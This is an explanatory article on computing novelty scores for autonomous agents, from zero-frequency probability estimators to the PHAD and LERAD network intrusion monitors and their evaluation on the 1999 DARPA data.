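# Novelty Scoring for Autonomous Agents: How Unfamiliar Observations Are Flagged Against Operating History

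## What a novelty score is and how to compute one

A novelty score measures how much an observation differs from earlier ones. Autonomous agents, which are programs or machines that take in observations and choose their own actions, can use the score to decide where to look, when to slow down and when to ask a person for help. A network monitor might score packets, a robot might score its camera images, and an agent built on a language model might score the tools and messages it encounters.

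Researchers have studied the problem for decades under several names, including novelty detection, anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection (data are out-of-distribution when they are unlike a model's training data). These terms overlap and are often used loosely. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues noted that there were thousands of papers but no consistent definition of what counts as novel. Much of the mathematics predates these papers and comes from statistics and text compression, where people had to assign probabilities to events that had not happened yet.

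### One reading per step

Suppose an agent watches a water pump and logs its state every minute as one of six words: normal, high, low, off, stalled or reversed. After 100 minutes, the log holds 60 readings of normal, 25 of high, 13 of low, one each of off and stalled, and none of reversed.

The log is the agent's operating history, the full or summarised record of past observations against which it compares new ones. In this example, six counts are a sufficient summary. The agent uses them to compute an online estimate, which is a probability based on the observations so far that it updates after each new one. The simplest online estimate is the raw frequency, the count of a value divided by the number of readings, which is 0.60 for normal and 0.01 for stalled.

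The agent scores an observation by its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent had assigned to it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A reading of normal scores 0.7 bits, high scores 2.0, low 2.9, and off or stalled 6.6. The unit comes from data compression. Chen and Goodman (1998) explain in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* that a model that gives a text probability p can be used to compress that text to −log2 p bits. An observation with higher surprisal therefore takes more bits to store under the agent's current model.

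Finally, the agent needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an observation. At a threshold of 6 bits, the pump monitor would flag only "off" and "stalled". If both were ordinary events, that would be two false alarms in 100 ordinary readings, a rate of 2%. Designers usually calibrate the threshold by scoring nominal data, recorded while the system was working properly, and choosing the value that gives the false-alarm rate they want. The agent must score each reading before adding it to the counts. Otherwise, a new value will already have a count of one when the agent looks it up.

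### The value with a count of zero

In minute 101 the pump runs in reverse. "Reversed" is an unseen value, meaning it never appears in the operating history, so its probability based on raw frequency is zero and its surprisal is infinite.

An infinite score raises an alarm, which is sometimes enough. But the score is infinite whether the log holds ten readings or ten million, and whether new values appear every few minutes or none has appeared for a year. An unseen value means very little when the log is short. The agent also cannot compute a useful hourly average if one of the scores is infinite.

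Researchers in text compression met the same obstacle and call it the zero-frequency problem. *The Zero Frequency Problem* (Witten and Bell, 1989) explains that a compression program must reserve some of its code space for events it has not seen, such as a new word. But if it reserves space for every conceivable event, it wastes most of that space, because many of those events never occur. Every remedy for the pump monitor has to determine how much probability to reserve for unseen events, and on what evidence.

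The oldest solution is to add one to the count of every possible value. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, trace this family of "add-constant" estimates to Laplace in 1814. If a value has count c among n readings and K values are possible, Laplace's estimate of its probability is (c + 1)/(n + K). For "reversed", this gives 1/106, or 6.7 bits.

The extra one follows from assuming that all possible probabilities are equally plausible before any data arrive. With two outcomes, reversed and not reversed, every probability p of a reversal from 0 to 1 starts with the same weight. After n readings without a reversal, the weight on each p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2). Averaging in the same way over all possible sets of six probabilities gives 1/(n + 6), which is Laplace's figure.

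In 1981, Krichevsky and Trofimov added one half instead of one. The estimate becomes (c + ½)/(n + K/2), so reversed gets 0.5/103, or 7.7 bits. The argument for one half comes from coding, where redundancy is the number of extra bits a scheme uses compared with the best fixed set of probabilities chosen in hindsight. Hutter (2013), in *Sparse Adaptive Dirichlet-Multinomial-like Processes*, notes that on long sequences one half is essentially the best constant for keeping redundancy low when the counts are as unfavorable as possible. A pump that spends most of its life in one state is far from that worst case.

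The Witten-Bell estimate takes into account how often new values have appeared, which adding a constant ignores. It counts the first appearance of each distinct value as an extra event, in addition to the readings themselves. The log has 100 readings and five distinct values, so the probability that the next reading is a new value is 5/105, which corresponds to 4.4 bits. The formula ignores when the five values first appeared, so some network monitors also weight an unseen value by the time since the last new one.

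Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited in part to Alan Turing, is based on the number of values that have occurred exactly once. A derivation that Pananjady and colleagues review shows why. It removes each of the 100 readings from the log in turn and checks whether the same value occurs among the other 99. If it does not, that reading would have been new to an agent that had seen only the others. This is true only of the off and stalled readings, so the estimated probability that the next reading will be new is 2/100, or 5.6 bits. Chen and Goodman point out that Witten-Bell approximates the same quantity, using the number of values that occur at least once (five) instead of the number that occur exactly once (two).

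### Why the four answers differ

For the same history, the unseen value scores between 4.4 and 7.7 bits depending on the estimator, which is nearly a tenfold range in probability. Part of the gap arises because the estimators reserve different amounts of probability for unseen values. They also estimate different quantities. Laplace and Krichevsky-Trofimov give the probability of one particular value, while Witten-Bell and Good-Turing give the probability that the next reading will be any new value, which statisticians call the missing mass. For the pump, the two quantities are equal because only one possible value has not been seen.

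Using this figure as a novelty score can make an unseen value look less novel than one that has already occurred. Under Witten-Bell, the value "off", which has occurred once, gets a probability of 1/105 and scores 6.7 bits, while "reversed", which has never occurred, scores 4.4. With a threshold of 6 bits, the agent would flag the second time the pump is off but not the first time it runs backwards. Good-Turing has the same defect if the agent shares the remaining 98% among the seen values in proportion to their counts. Laplace and Krichevsky-Trofimov always score an unseen value as more novel than one that has occurred. An agent that relies on missing mass should check separately for a count of zero and use the estimate to judge how significant that zero is.

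Good-Turing has another weakness in small histories. The full method replaces a count r by (r + 1) × n(r+1)/n(r), where n(r) is the number of values that occur exactly r times. In the pump's log, off and stalled each occur once and no value occurs exactly twice, so the formula gives both an adjusted count of zero. Chen and Goodman warn that one must first smooth the n(r) figures to fill such gaps. If off and stalled had each occurred twice, no value would have occurred exactly once, so the missing mass would be zero and an unseen value would again have infinite surprisal.

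*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of Good-Turing between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. At n = 100, the square root of that is about 8 percentage points, four times the 2% estimate. This is the error for the least favourable distribution, and it will be smaller for most logs. However, surprisal is more sensitive to estimation error than these figures suggest, because it depends on ratios. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the score by a whole bit, however small the probability. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about the source of the data, no estimator gets the ratio right for every distribution, even with unlimited readings. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) still treats Good-Turing as the traditional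 choice, and describes a correction for a bias that was hidden in the original derivation because it treated the sample size as random.

A more serious problem for an agent is that successive readings are rarely independent. A pump that stalls tends to stay stalled. If it stalls once for ten minutes, the log shows ten "stalled" readings instead of one, so the leave-one-out estimate is that nothing is missing. Pananjady and colleagues analyze an extreme case, a "sticky" process that usually repeats its last value and draws a fresh one only with a small probability p. With a million equally common values, p = 1%, and 1,000 readings, the agent will see roughly ten values, so the true missing mass is above 99.9%, while the Good-Turing estimate is on average 1% or less.

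Their fix is to leave out a window of readings instead of a single one. The agent checks whether a value occurs anywhere in the log outside the readings taken within one mixing time of it, which is roughly how long the process takes to become independent of its starting state. The squared error of this windowed estimate shrinks roughly as the mixing time divided by n, the number of readings. An agent whose surroundings have a mixing time of ten steps therefore needs about ten times as many readings for the same accuracy as one whose surroundings have a mixing time of one step. This is a useful rule of thumb for deciding whether to trust a log that covers only a day.

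### When nobody knows how many values are possible

Laplace's score of 6.7 bits depended on the assumption that the pump has six states. If the agent instead logs a one-byte status code, which has 256 possible values, and the counts stay the same, the probability of a particular unseen code is 1/356, so its score rises to 8.5 bits even though the pump has not changed.

Add-one gives the 251 unseen codes a combined probability of 251/356, so the agent expects the next reading to be new with a probability of 71%, even though 95 of the 100 readings in its history repeated an earlier one. The probability of Normal drops from 60% to 17%. Adding one half to each count instead of one still gives the unseen codes 55%. As Chen and Goodman observe, add-one gives every value a probability of zero if the set of possible values is infinite.

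Estimators for unknown alphabets (in coding theory, an "alphabet" is the set of possible values) avoid this by first fixing the total probability of all unseen values. *Sparse Sequential Dirichlet Coding* (Veness and Hutter, 2012) describes an early and very simple one. It applies the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule to the values that have occurred and reserves a total probability of 1/(n + 1) for the rest, where n is the length of the log. For the pump that is 1/101, or 6.7 bits. The reserved probability depends only on n, so if two logs are equally long, it is the same for a source that has produced five distinct values as for one that has produced ninety.

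Hutter's later estimator corrects this. Let m be the number of distinct values so far, and set

β = m / (2 ln((n + 1)/m)).

A value with count c gets probability c/(n + β), and all unseen values together get β/(n + β). For the pump, m = 5 and n = 100, so β is 0.83 and the unseen share is 0.8%, or 6.9 bits. Off and stalled score 6.7 bits, so unseen values correctly score higher, though only slightly. The calculation doesn't use the size of the alphabet.

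Hutter derived β by minimising redundancy for the counts that a sequence actually has, so values that never occur add no redundancy. Krichevsky and Trofimov's constant guards against the worst possible counts instead. Hutter's derivation gives twice this β, but he recommends halving it in practice because the halved version does slightly better unless m is extremely small. The formula adapts to the source. The unseen share would be 0.1% if all 100 readings had been normal, and 98% if all 100 had been different. Good-Turing would return exactly 0 in the first case, ruling out a new value, and exactly 1 in the second, ruling out a repeat.

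| Estimate | The unseen value, 6 possible | A value that has occurred once | All unseen values together, 256 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.9% (6.7 bits) | 1.9% (5.7 bits) | 71% |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov | 0.5% (7.7 bits) | 1.5% (6.1 bits) | 55% |
| Witten-Bell | 4.8% (4.4 bits) | 1.0% (6.7 bits) | 4.8% |
| Good-Turing, rest shared by count | 2.0% (5.6 bits) | 1.0% (6.7 bits) | 2.0% |
| Hutter | 0.8% (6.9 bits) | 1.0% (6.7 bits) | 0.8% |

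The alphabet matters again if the agent wants to score a particular new value rather than the event that something new has appeared, because it must then divide the unseen share among the values it has not seen. Splitting Hutter's 0.8% evenly over 251 codes gives each code a score of 14.9 bits. Hutter also allows an uneven split that gives more to values with short descriptions, which works even when the list of possible values is infinite.

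As the log grows, scores also rise for values that have never occurred or have stopped occurring. Under Laplace, with six possible values, an unseen value scores 6.7 bits after 100 readings and 13.3 after 10,000. A value that occurred once in the first 100 readings and never again rises from 5.7 bits to 12.3. For many purposes that is desirable, since something long absent deserves a second look. But a fixed threshold that suited the first day will flag a good deal more by the end of the month, even if the pump's behavior has not changed.

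### Images and text

All this depends on values that recur, and camera images do not. An 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has 256^7,056 possible values, a number with about 17,000 digits. A robot can drive down the same corridor every day and never record the same image twice. Sentences longer than a few words also rarely repeat.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, encountered this problem with agents that play video games. The count for a given screen is almost always zero, so it doesn't measure how novel the screen is. They argue that a better estimate for unseen values doesn't help either. Even an unknown-alphabet method like Hutter's assigns each unseen screen only a small and shrinking probability, whether that screen differs from an old one by a single pixel or shows a new part of the game. The score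 has to generalize across similar observations. There are three common ways to do this.

One approach is to learn a density. The designer trains a model that assigns a probability, or a probability density for continuous data, to any image or text, and the agent computes surprisal as before. Bellemare and colleagues used a fairly crude pixel-by-pixel model and converted its probabilities into "pseudo-counts" that replace the missing visit counts. The probability such a model assigns to an observation can still fail to match how familiar the observation is. If the model predicts each pixel from the neighbouring ones, a blank grey frame is easy to predict and gets a low novelty score even if the camera has never produced one.

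A novelty score can also be computed from prediction or reconstruction error, without estimating probabilities. The designer trains a neural network either to predict the next observation from the current one or to compress an observation into a short code and reconstruct it. Networks tend to make smaller errors on observations that resemble their training data, so the size of the error serves as the novelty score. The score does not always fall with experience. For example, leaves moving in the wind or a flickering screen will keep the prediction error high however often the agent has seen them.

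The remaining substitute is distance in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an image or text, so that similar items lie close together. The agent keeps the embeddings of past observations and scores a new one by its distance to the nearest of them. This comes closest to the everyday sense of "unlike anything seen before", and the agent can show a person the nearest match. However, it takes memory and search time, and it can't detect differences that the embedding doesn't capture. If the network maps a dry road and an icy road to nearly the same numbers, no threshold will separate them.

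Unlike bits computed from counts, these scores have no natural scale. A reconstruction error of 0.3 is meaningful only when compared with the errors on nominal data, so calibration is necessary.

### Novelty and surprise

The word "surprisal" can lead readers to confuse novelty with surprise. An observation is novel if the agent has not met it before, and surprising if the agent did not expect it just then. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, complain that researchers use the two words more or less interchangeably, and distinguish them by mechanism. A system has to consult its memory to detect novelty. Detecting surprise requires it to compare an observation with a prediction, which it can do without searching its memory.

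*Surprise and novelty in the brain* (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with sequences of shapes. A viewer watches red squares and red circles alternate for a long time. If a circle then appears where a square was due, it is surprising but not novel, because the viewer has seen that circle dozens of times. The opposite case arises if the pattern switches to blue squares followed by blue triangles. The viewer expects the triangle the second time it appears, although triangles are still unfamiliar. Similarly, an operator who has scheduled the pump's first reverse run for noon expects it, although the pump has never run in reverse before.

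Novelty and surprise are both negative logarithms of a probability, but they use different probabilities. Gerstner's lecture slides on reinforcement learning (learning from reward), *The role of exploration, novelty, and surprise in RL*, define novelty as −log((C + 1)/(t + K)), where C is the number of times the agent has been in a state, t is the number of steps and K is the number of states. This is the surprisal of Laplace's estimate of the state's probability. Surprise is instead based on transition counts, which record how often the current reading has followed the previous one. If a log of 100 readings alternates between square and circle and ends on a circle, and the next reading is another circle, the novelty is 1 bit because circles make up half the log. But the 49 earlier circles were each followed by a square, so the Laplace estimate for a circle following a circle is 1/51, and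 the surprise is 5.7 bits.

Some evidence suggests that brains keep novelty and surprise separate. Modirshanechi and colleagues discuss a population of neurons in the visual cortex of mice that responds strongly to new images but not to familiar images in the wrong place. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) had people find their way through a sequence of pictures towards a goal, and changed the rules along the way. The model that fitted their choices needed both quantities. Novelty drove exploration before people first found a reward, and surprise made them learn faster. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* compared models of exploration by fitting them to two thirds of the participants and testing them on the rest. Novelty-seeking predicted most people's choices better than surprise-seeking or information-seeking did.

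Whether an artificial agent should flag novelty or surprise depends on what the flag is for. Novelty is useful to a robot deciding what to photograph, but a robot that needs to know whether its model of the world is out of date should use surprise, because a changed world can consist entirely of familiar things in an unfamiliar order.

### New to the world, to the sensors or to the agent

An agent computes any novelty score from its observations, which capture only part of the world's state. Boult and colleagues build their framework on this difference between the world and what the agent observes. They call a state of the world a world novelty if it is sufficiently unlike every state the agent has been through, an observation novelty if the readings it produces are sufficiently unlike all earlier readings, and an agent novelty if the agent fails to match those readings to anything it knows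 or classifies them as new. Each can occur without the others.

Boult and colleagues use CartPole as their worked example. In this standard simulation, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The simulation has values for gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the strength of each push, but the agent receives only four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. If the simulation also contains a second cart and pole that the agent cannot see and that never touch the first, altering them changes the world without changing the readings. This is an imperceptible novelty, and no score computed from those readings will detect it. A transmission glitch can also produce strange readings when nothing in the world has changed, which Boult and colleagues call a faux novelty. They use the term ignored novelty for cases where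 the world or the readings are new and the agent does not register it.

The framework's definitions compare a new state with everything the agent has experienced, whether or not the agent remembers it. A real operating history contains less, because agents summarise and delete records. An agent that has forgotten last winter, for example, will flag the first snow as new. Under the framework this is another faux novelty, and fixing it requires a longer memory rather than a better score.

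The simulations also show that novelty does not always harm performance. Boult and colleagues tested, in altered worlds, a near-optimal agent that kept assuming the original physics. Within broad limits, changing gravity or push strength did not affect how long the pole stayed up, which they had not expected. A steady sideways force on the cart made the agent perform worse, and stronger forces had a larger effect. Both kinds of change were novel by the framework's measure. Distinguishing harmful novelty from harmless novelty requires a second quantity, regret, which is how much worse the agent does than it could have done. The agent can usually work out its regret only afterwards.

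### How many flags are real

A designer who uses a novelty score as a warning assumes that hazards look novel. Even when that assumption is correct, hazards are usually rare, which strongly affects how likely a flag is to indicate one.

Suppose that 1 observation in 1,000 is hazardous, and that the detector flags 90% of hazards and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 observations, 100 are hazardous, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary observations, which is 4,995. Hazards therefore make up 1.8% of the 5,085 flags. At these rates, an agent that takes one observation per second would get about 78 correct warnings a day and more than 4,300 false ones.

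Even a detector that missed no hazards would raise the share of flags that are hazards only to 2.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more, but for half of all flags to be hazards, the detector could flag no more than about 1 in 1,100 ordinary observations. A second check on the flagged observations is often easier to build. If it also caught 90% of hazards and flagged 5% of ordinary observations, and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would pass 81 hazards and about 250 false alarms, so roughly one warning in four would be real. Two checks that use the same camera image will seldom be independent, though, and the gain shrinks to the extent that both wrongly flag the same odd but harmless scenes.

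## A network monitor that scores values it has never seen

A novelty score for a busy network must have a very low false-alarm rate, because observations arrive by the million and very few are hostile. *PHAD* (Mahoney and Chan, 2001) describes a monitor that reads packets, the small blocks of data computers use to send everything from web pages to email. Its operating history was a week of traffic containing 12.8 million packets. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 180 false alarms a day. Mahoney and Chan allowed ten a day.

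PHAD (packet header anomaly detection) reads only a packet's header, which holds addresses, lengths and control settings. It scores a header value above zero only if that value never occurred in the history. The rule assumes that attacks often exploit bugs and that bugs tend to survive in rarely used features, so a packet that triggers a bug is likely to contain a setting that ordinary traffic does not.

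### The forerunner: sequences of system calls

The idea came from earlier work on single computers. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) monitored system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. Short stretches of a program's calls repeat, even though the complete sequence may never repeat. For each call, they recorded which calls came one position later, two positions later and so on.

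One example starts from a normal run of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. Pairing each call with those up to three positions after it gives 18 pairs to check. If a new run has "open" instead of "mmap" as its fourth call, four of the 18 pairs are missing from the record, a mismatch rate of 22%.

The records were small. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries, almost all of which appeared within the first 3,000 calls. In traces of successful attacks on sendmail, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs were missing from the record. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and had not yet tested a mail server in everyday use, so they gave no false-alarm rate. They also expected to miss an intruder who logs in to someone else's account, because the monitored programs would then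 make their usual calls.

*The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008), a later review, showed how much such a history depends on where it was recorded. Only 29% of the call sequences a printing program produced at MIT also occurred when the same program ran at the University of New Mexico. A history recorded at one site would therefore have made much of the other site's ordinary work look novel. Many of the anomalies the method found were harmless faults, such as failed print jobs.

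### Deriving the score

Forrest's monitor counted all mismatches equally, whereas PHAD estimates how unlikely each one is. Suppose a header field has appeared n times during training and has taken r distinct values. Each value was new once, so r of the n observations were new. If that rate continues, the chance that the next observation will be new is about r/n. With millions of packets, this is practically the same as the Witten-Bell estimate.

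PHAD scores a value by the inverse of its probability, so an unseen value starts with a score of n/r. The logarithm of the score is a surprisal, and for a single field the score and the surprisal would rank observations in the same order.

The ratio r/n is flawed because it doesn't account for time. Mahoney and Chan noted that it probably overestimates the chance of a new value, because most new values appear early in training. New values also tend to arrive in bursts. If someone installs a new program, every packet it sends may carry the same unfamiliar setting. During training, the first such packet adds the setting to the record and the rest count as familiar. PHAD freezes the record when training ends, so after that every packet in the burst would get the same high score.

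The remedy is a second factor, t, which is the time since the field last produced an unseen value. If something last happened t seconds ago, a rough estimate of the chance that it will happen in the next second is 1/t. Multiplying the two estimates gives r/(t·n), and the inverse is the score:

score = t·n/r.

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) gives a small example that measures time in observations. The monitor trains on *ababc*, so n = 5 and r = 3, and then sees *aadad*. Each *a* is familiar and scores zero. When the first *d* arrives, the last new value was the *c* three observations earlier, so t = 3 and the score is 3 × 5/3 = 5. The second *d* still counts as unseen because the record of seen values doesn't change after training. It comes two observations after the first, so its score is 2 × 5/3 = 3.33. A third *d* immediately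 afterward would score 1.67.

The product is a heuristic for ranking alarms, not a probability. Both r/n and 1/t estimate how often new values occur, r/n over all of training and 1/t over the time since the last new value. For the first *d*, these estimates are 60% and 33%. Their product, 20%, is lower than either and doesn't correspond to any definite event.

All values in a field also share the factor t, so one unseen value lowers the score of a different one that follows it. *Learning Rules for Anomaly Detection of Hostile Network Traffic* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) gives an example for LERAD, a later monitor that uses the same score. In training, two requests to a web server begin with the word GET, at times 1 and 2, so n = 2 and r = 1. A request beginning with POST at time 6 scores 10, because t runs from time 1, when GET was new. A second POST at time 8 scores 4. A request beginning with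 HEAD at time 9 scores only 2, although HEAD has never occurred before either. A real attack can therefore fall below the threshold if it arrives just after a harmless new value in the same field.

Forrest's group came to treat bursts of anomalies in the opposite way. Their 2008 review describes pH, an extension to the Linux operating system that delays unusual system calls. An isolated anomaly causes a delay that users seldom notice, but the delay grows exponentially when anomalies cluster. Real attacks tended to cause delays of hours or days, long enough for many network connections to time out. The two designs suit different responses. PHAD sends alarms to a person, who learns little from repeated alarms about one event. pH slows the running program, and Forrest's group had found that attacks usually show up as clusters of anomalies in a program's calls.

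### Thirty-three fields and 32 ranges

PHAD keeps a separate record for each of 33 header fields. When a packet has unseen values in several fields, PHAD adds those fields' scores. Multiplying the scores would give the inverse probability of the whole combination if the fields were independent, but they are not, since a single malformed packet can produce unusual values in several fields at once.

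Mahoney and Chan justified the sum with what they called a crude extension of the model for one field. They treated k unseen values in one packet as k unseen values in a row, all with the same t·n/r. The first has probability r/(t·n), and the later ones have probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to (k − 1)/k. The product of these probabilities is r/(t·n) divided by k. Its inverse is k times the score of one field, which is also what addition gives. Two fields that each score a million therefore give the packet a score of two million, whereas multiplying the scores would give a trillion. One field often dominates the sum. In nine of the 20 highest-scoring alarms in their test, a single field supplied at least 98% of the total.

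Some fields are four bytes long and can hold more than four billion different values. Storing every value that occurs would take too much memory and make the monitor flag a packet for being one byte longer than any seen before. PHAD stores at most 32 ranges for each field. When a new value would exceed that limit, PHAD merges the two closest ranges. For example, merging turns the list 1, 3–5, 8 into 1–5, 8, and 2 then counts as familiar although it has never occurred. The whole model fits into about 8 kilobytes.

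Merging ranges lets the score generalize across similar values, which scores for camera images must also do. After a week of training, the ranges for packet length had merged into one, from 38 to 1,500 bytes, and PHAD accepted any length in between. However, a hostile value inside a merged range also scores zero.

For a field with merged ranges, r is the number of times PHAD added a value because it fell outside the list. The table shows four fields after the week of training.

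| Header field | Additions to the list (r) | Packets with the field (n) | n/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment pointer | 2 | 12,715,589 | 6.4 million |
| Time to live | 10 | 12,715,589 | 1.3 million |
| Source address | 293 | 12,715,589 | 43,000 |
| TCP source port | 3,546 | 10,617,293 | 3,000 |

The fragment pointer records whether a packet is a piece of a larger one, and it took only two values in a week. If both fields have gone equally long without a new value, an unseen fragment pointer value scores about 2,000 times as high as an unseen port number, which identifies the program that sent the packet. PHAD therefore relies very little on addresses and ports, the fields that most network monitors of the time watched. Of the attacks it detected, only eight depended on an address and none on a port.

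PHAD starts merging a field's values only when all 32 of the field's places are full. The time-to-live field had taken only ten values, including 127 and 254, so PHAD scored 126 and 253 as novel although each was one away from a familiar value. Those two values later cast doubt on much of the test result.

### The test on the 1999 data

The US defense research agency DARPA and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a simulated air force base network in 1999 to compare intrusion detectors. The network had four real target machines and software that imitated hundreds of other computers and thousands of users. Mahoney and Chan trained PHAD on seven days without attacks and tested it on nine days from the following two weeks, during which the organizers launched 201 attacks. An alarm counted as a detection if it included the address of a machine involved in the attack and came within 60 seconds of it.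 They set the threshold to allow 100 false alarms in total, or ten a day.

PHAD detected 67 of the 201 attacks. Removing duplicate alarms that named the same address within a minute raised the number to 72. An attack counts once however many alarms it causes, but each repeated false alarm counts toward the limit of 100. Removing the repeats left room for lower-scoring alarms, some of which identified real attacks.

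The monitor did best on attacks that depend on malformed packets. It detected all three instances of teardrop, which crashes a computer by sending overlapping fragments, and all four of dosnuke, which sends data marked urgent to a Windows service that cannot handle it. Most of the attacks it missed exploited server programs or came from someone who already had access, and left the headers looking ordinary. It also missed land, which crashes a machine with a packet whose source and destination addresses are the same. Both addresses are familiar and only the combination is unusual, so a monitor that examines one field at a time cannot detect it. Scoring pairs of fields did not help overall, however, since the version that did so detected 62 attacks, the same number as the equivalent single-field version.

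The result somewhat overstates PHAD's performance, because Mahoney and Chan had the test data while they developed it and used that data to choose the best of about a dozen variants. They gave this warning themselves when they compared PHAD with the systems in the original evaluation.

One variant scored values by their overall frequency, using Laplace's add-one estimate after sorting each field's values into 1,000 bins. It detected only eight attacks. A version that combined the same bins with t·n/r detected 64, so the binning did not cause the low count.

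Bursts explain part of the gap. Under Laplace's estimate, a harmless new setting gets the same high score in every packet that carries it, so one program that sends 100 such packets can use up the allowance of false alarms. With t·n/r, the first packet after a long quiet period scores highly and the rest score very little. Removing duplicate alarms has a similar effect and raised the Laplace version from 8 detections to 27.

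But 27 is far below the 67 that the binned version of PHAD reached after the same step. Laplace's estimate also leaves out r, so if the fragment pointer takes a third value after 12.7 million packets with only two, that value scores no higher than another new address. Mahoney and Chan concluded that the time since an event predicts better than its average rate. But their comparison changes both factors at once, and none of their variants kept r/n while leaving out t, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recency.

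### Learning from days that contained attacks

The seven training days contained only nominal data because the organizers had kept attacks out of them. A monitor on a working network rarely has that guarantee, and any attack in its history becomes part of what it treats as normal. Mahoney and Chan tested this by training PHAD for each test day on the day before, attacks included. It detected 35 attacks, compared with an average of about 52 when trained on a single attack-free day.

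The clean days varied from 34 detections to 64, so the worst clean day did no better than the contaminated ones. PHAD found 66 attacks after five clean days of training, almost as many as after seven, but lost more than a fifth of its detections on average when it trained on only one.

Mahoney and Chan used a rough calculation to check whether an attack in the history hid only later attacks of its own type or other types too. The 201 attacks belonged to 59 types, so each type occurred about 3.4 times in ten days and had roughly a 34% chance of having occurred the day before. If each attack hid only its own type, detections should fall by about a third. They fell by 33%, which suggests that attacks did little to hide other types.

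Mahoney (2002), in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes*, ran a similar test on a successor called NETAD, which reads the first 48 bytes of selected packets. With 100 false alarms allowed, NETAD detected 132 of 185 attacks when it learned from a clean week and then stopped. It detected 111 when it kept learning during the two weeks of attacks, and 70 when it had no clean week. The attacks belonged to 58 types. If all attacks of one type had looked identical, a monitor that learned each one as it arrived could hardly have detected more than 58, so many repeats must have differed enough to score as new.

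NETAD also addressed a weakness in PHAD that makes contamination worse. PHAD scores a value that occurred once in 12 million packets the same as one that occurred in every packet, so a single attack is enough to give its values a score of zero from then on. Mahoney added a second term to the score, roughly the time since a value last occurred divided by the number of times it occurred in training. A value that appeared in one packet long ago now gets a high score, while one that appears constantly scores close to zero. Combining frequency with recency in this way raised the number of detections from 120 to 132.

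### How much of the result came from the simulation

The time-to-live field accounted for 33 of PHAD's 67 detections. Each router lowers this counter by one when it forwards a packet, so that lost packets eventually expire. A counter that starts at 255 reaches 253 after two routers. Most of these detections came from packets with values of 126 or 253, neither of which had occurred in training.

Mahoney and Chan doubted that this had anything to do with the attacks. They thought the organizers had most likely launched the attacks from a real machine two routers away from the recording point, while all the other machines were at most one router away. If so, PHAD had in effect been detecting the organizers' own computer. Without the time-to-live field, it detected 48 attacks, or 54 after duplicates were removed. The field's values would also have varied far more on a real network. When Mahoney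 and Chan recorded a million packets at a university web server, they found 80 different time-to-live values in nine hours.

Two years later they looked for other artefacts with a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of each incoming connection request, records which of the 256 possible values occur in training, and flags any other value, with at most one alarm a minute. When it read the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The best four systems in the original evaluation had found a similar share, between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. Some of the attacks the detector flagged were on public web and mail servers, where requests from new addresses are normal.

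Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic from a university server into both the training and the test data. The same detector found no attacks and raised no false alarms. The simulated connection requests had come from only 29 addresses and the real ones from 24,924, so presumably every value of that byte had already occurred in training. Another version, which read the first byte of the address, still detected one type of attack. That attack forges addresses from a part of the address space that nobody used, so the values it flagged were genuinely new.

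The individual simulated machines were realistic enough. Packets from a simulated Solaris computer, for example, looked almost identical to those from a real one. But the simulation contained too few different sources, so its range of normal values was narrow and stopped growing early. It also lacked the harmless mistakes of real traffic, such as web requests with "Connection" spelled with three n's. These mistakes made up about 1 in 10,000 real packets. On a network as busy as the simulated one, that would be about 180 a day, many times the number of false alarms PHAD was allowed.

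With time to live included and the traffic filtered to incoming requests, PHAD detected 76 attacks in the simulated data. In three different mixtures with real traffic, it detected 18, 32 and 25. Mahoney and Chan also judged whether each detection came from a field that the attack would be expected to change. In the mixture with 25 detections, 19 passed this test (76%), compared with 31 of the 76 in the simulated data (41%). Adding real traffic removed most of the spurious detections, but it also reduced the number of legitimate ones. The real traffic came from a single server and contained some attacks, so the exact figures would differ elsewhere.

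In *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks*, Mahoney (2003) reported that his best system had detected 75% of attacks by outsiders in the simulated data, but he called this result misleading. In a setting like the university server, he expected a detection rate of 30% at ten false alarms a day, or 47% at 50.

Mahoney and Chan also tested LERAD on the server's own traffic, which contained real attacks. LERAD learned from each week and monitored the next, and most training weeks contained attacks. Two versions running side by side, each set to allow ten false alarms a day, found an average of three of the six kinds of attack that Mahoney and Chan had identified in ten weeks of recordings. One of the three was usually a scan for weak points from inside the network, which Mahoney and Chan considered the most dangerous of the six. At that setting, the two versions would have raised more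 than 450 false alarms over the nine monitored weeks, or about 150 for each kind of attack found.

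## A robot that picks out unfamiliar scenes and loses interest in repeats

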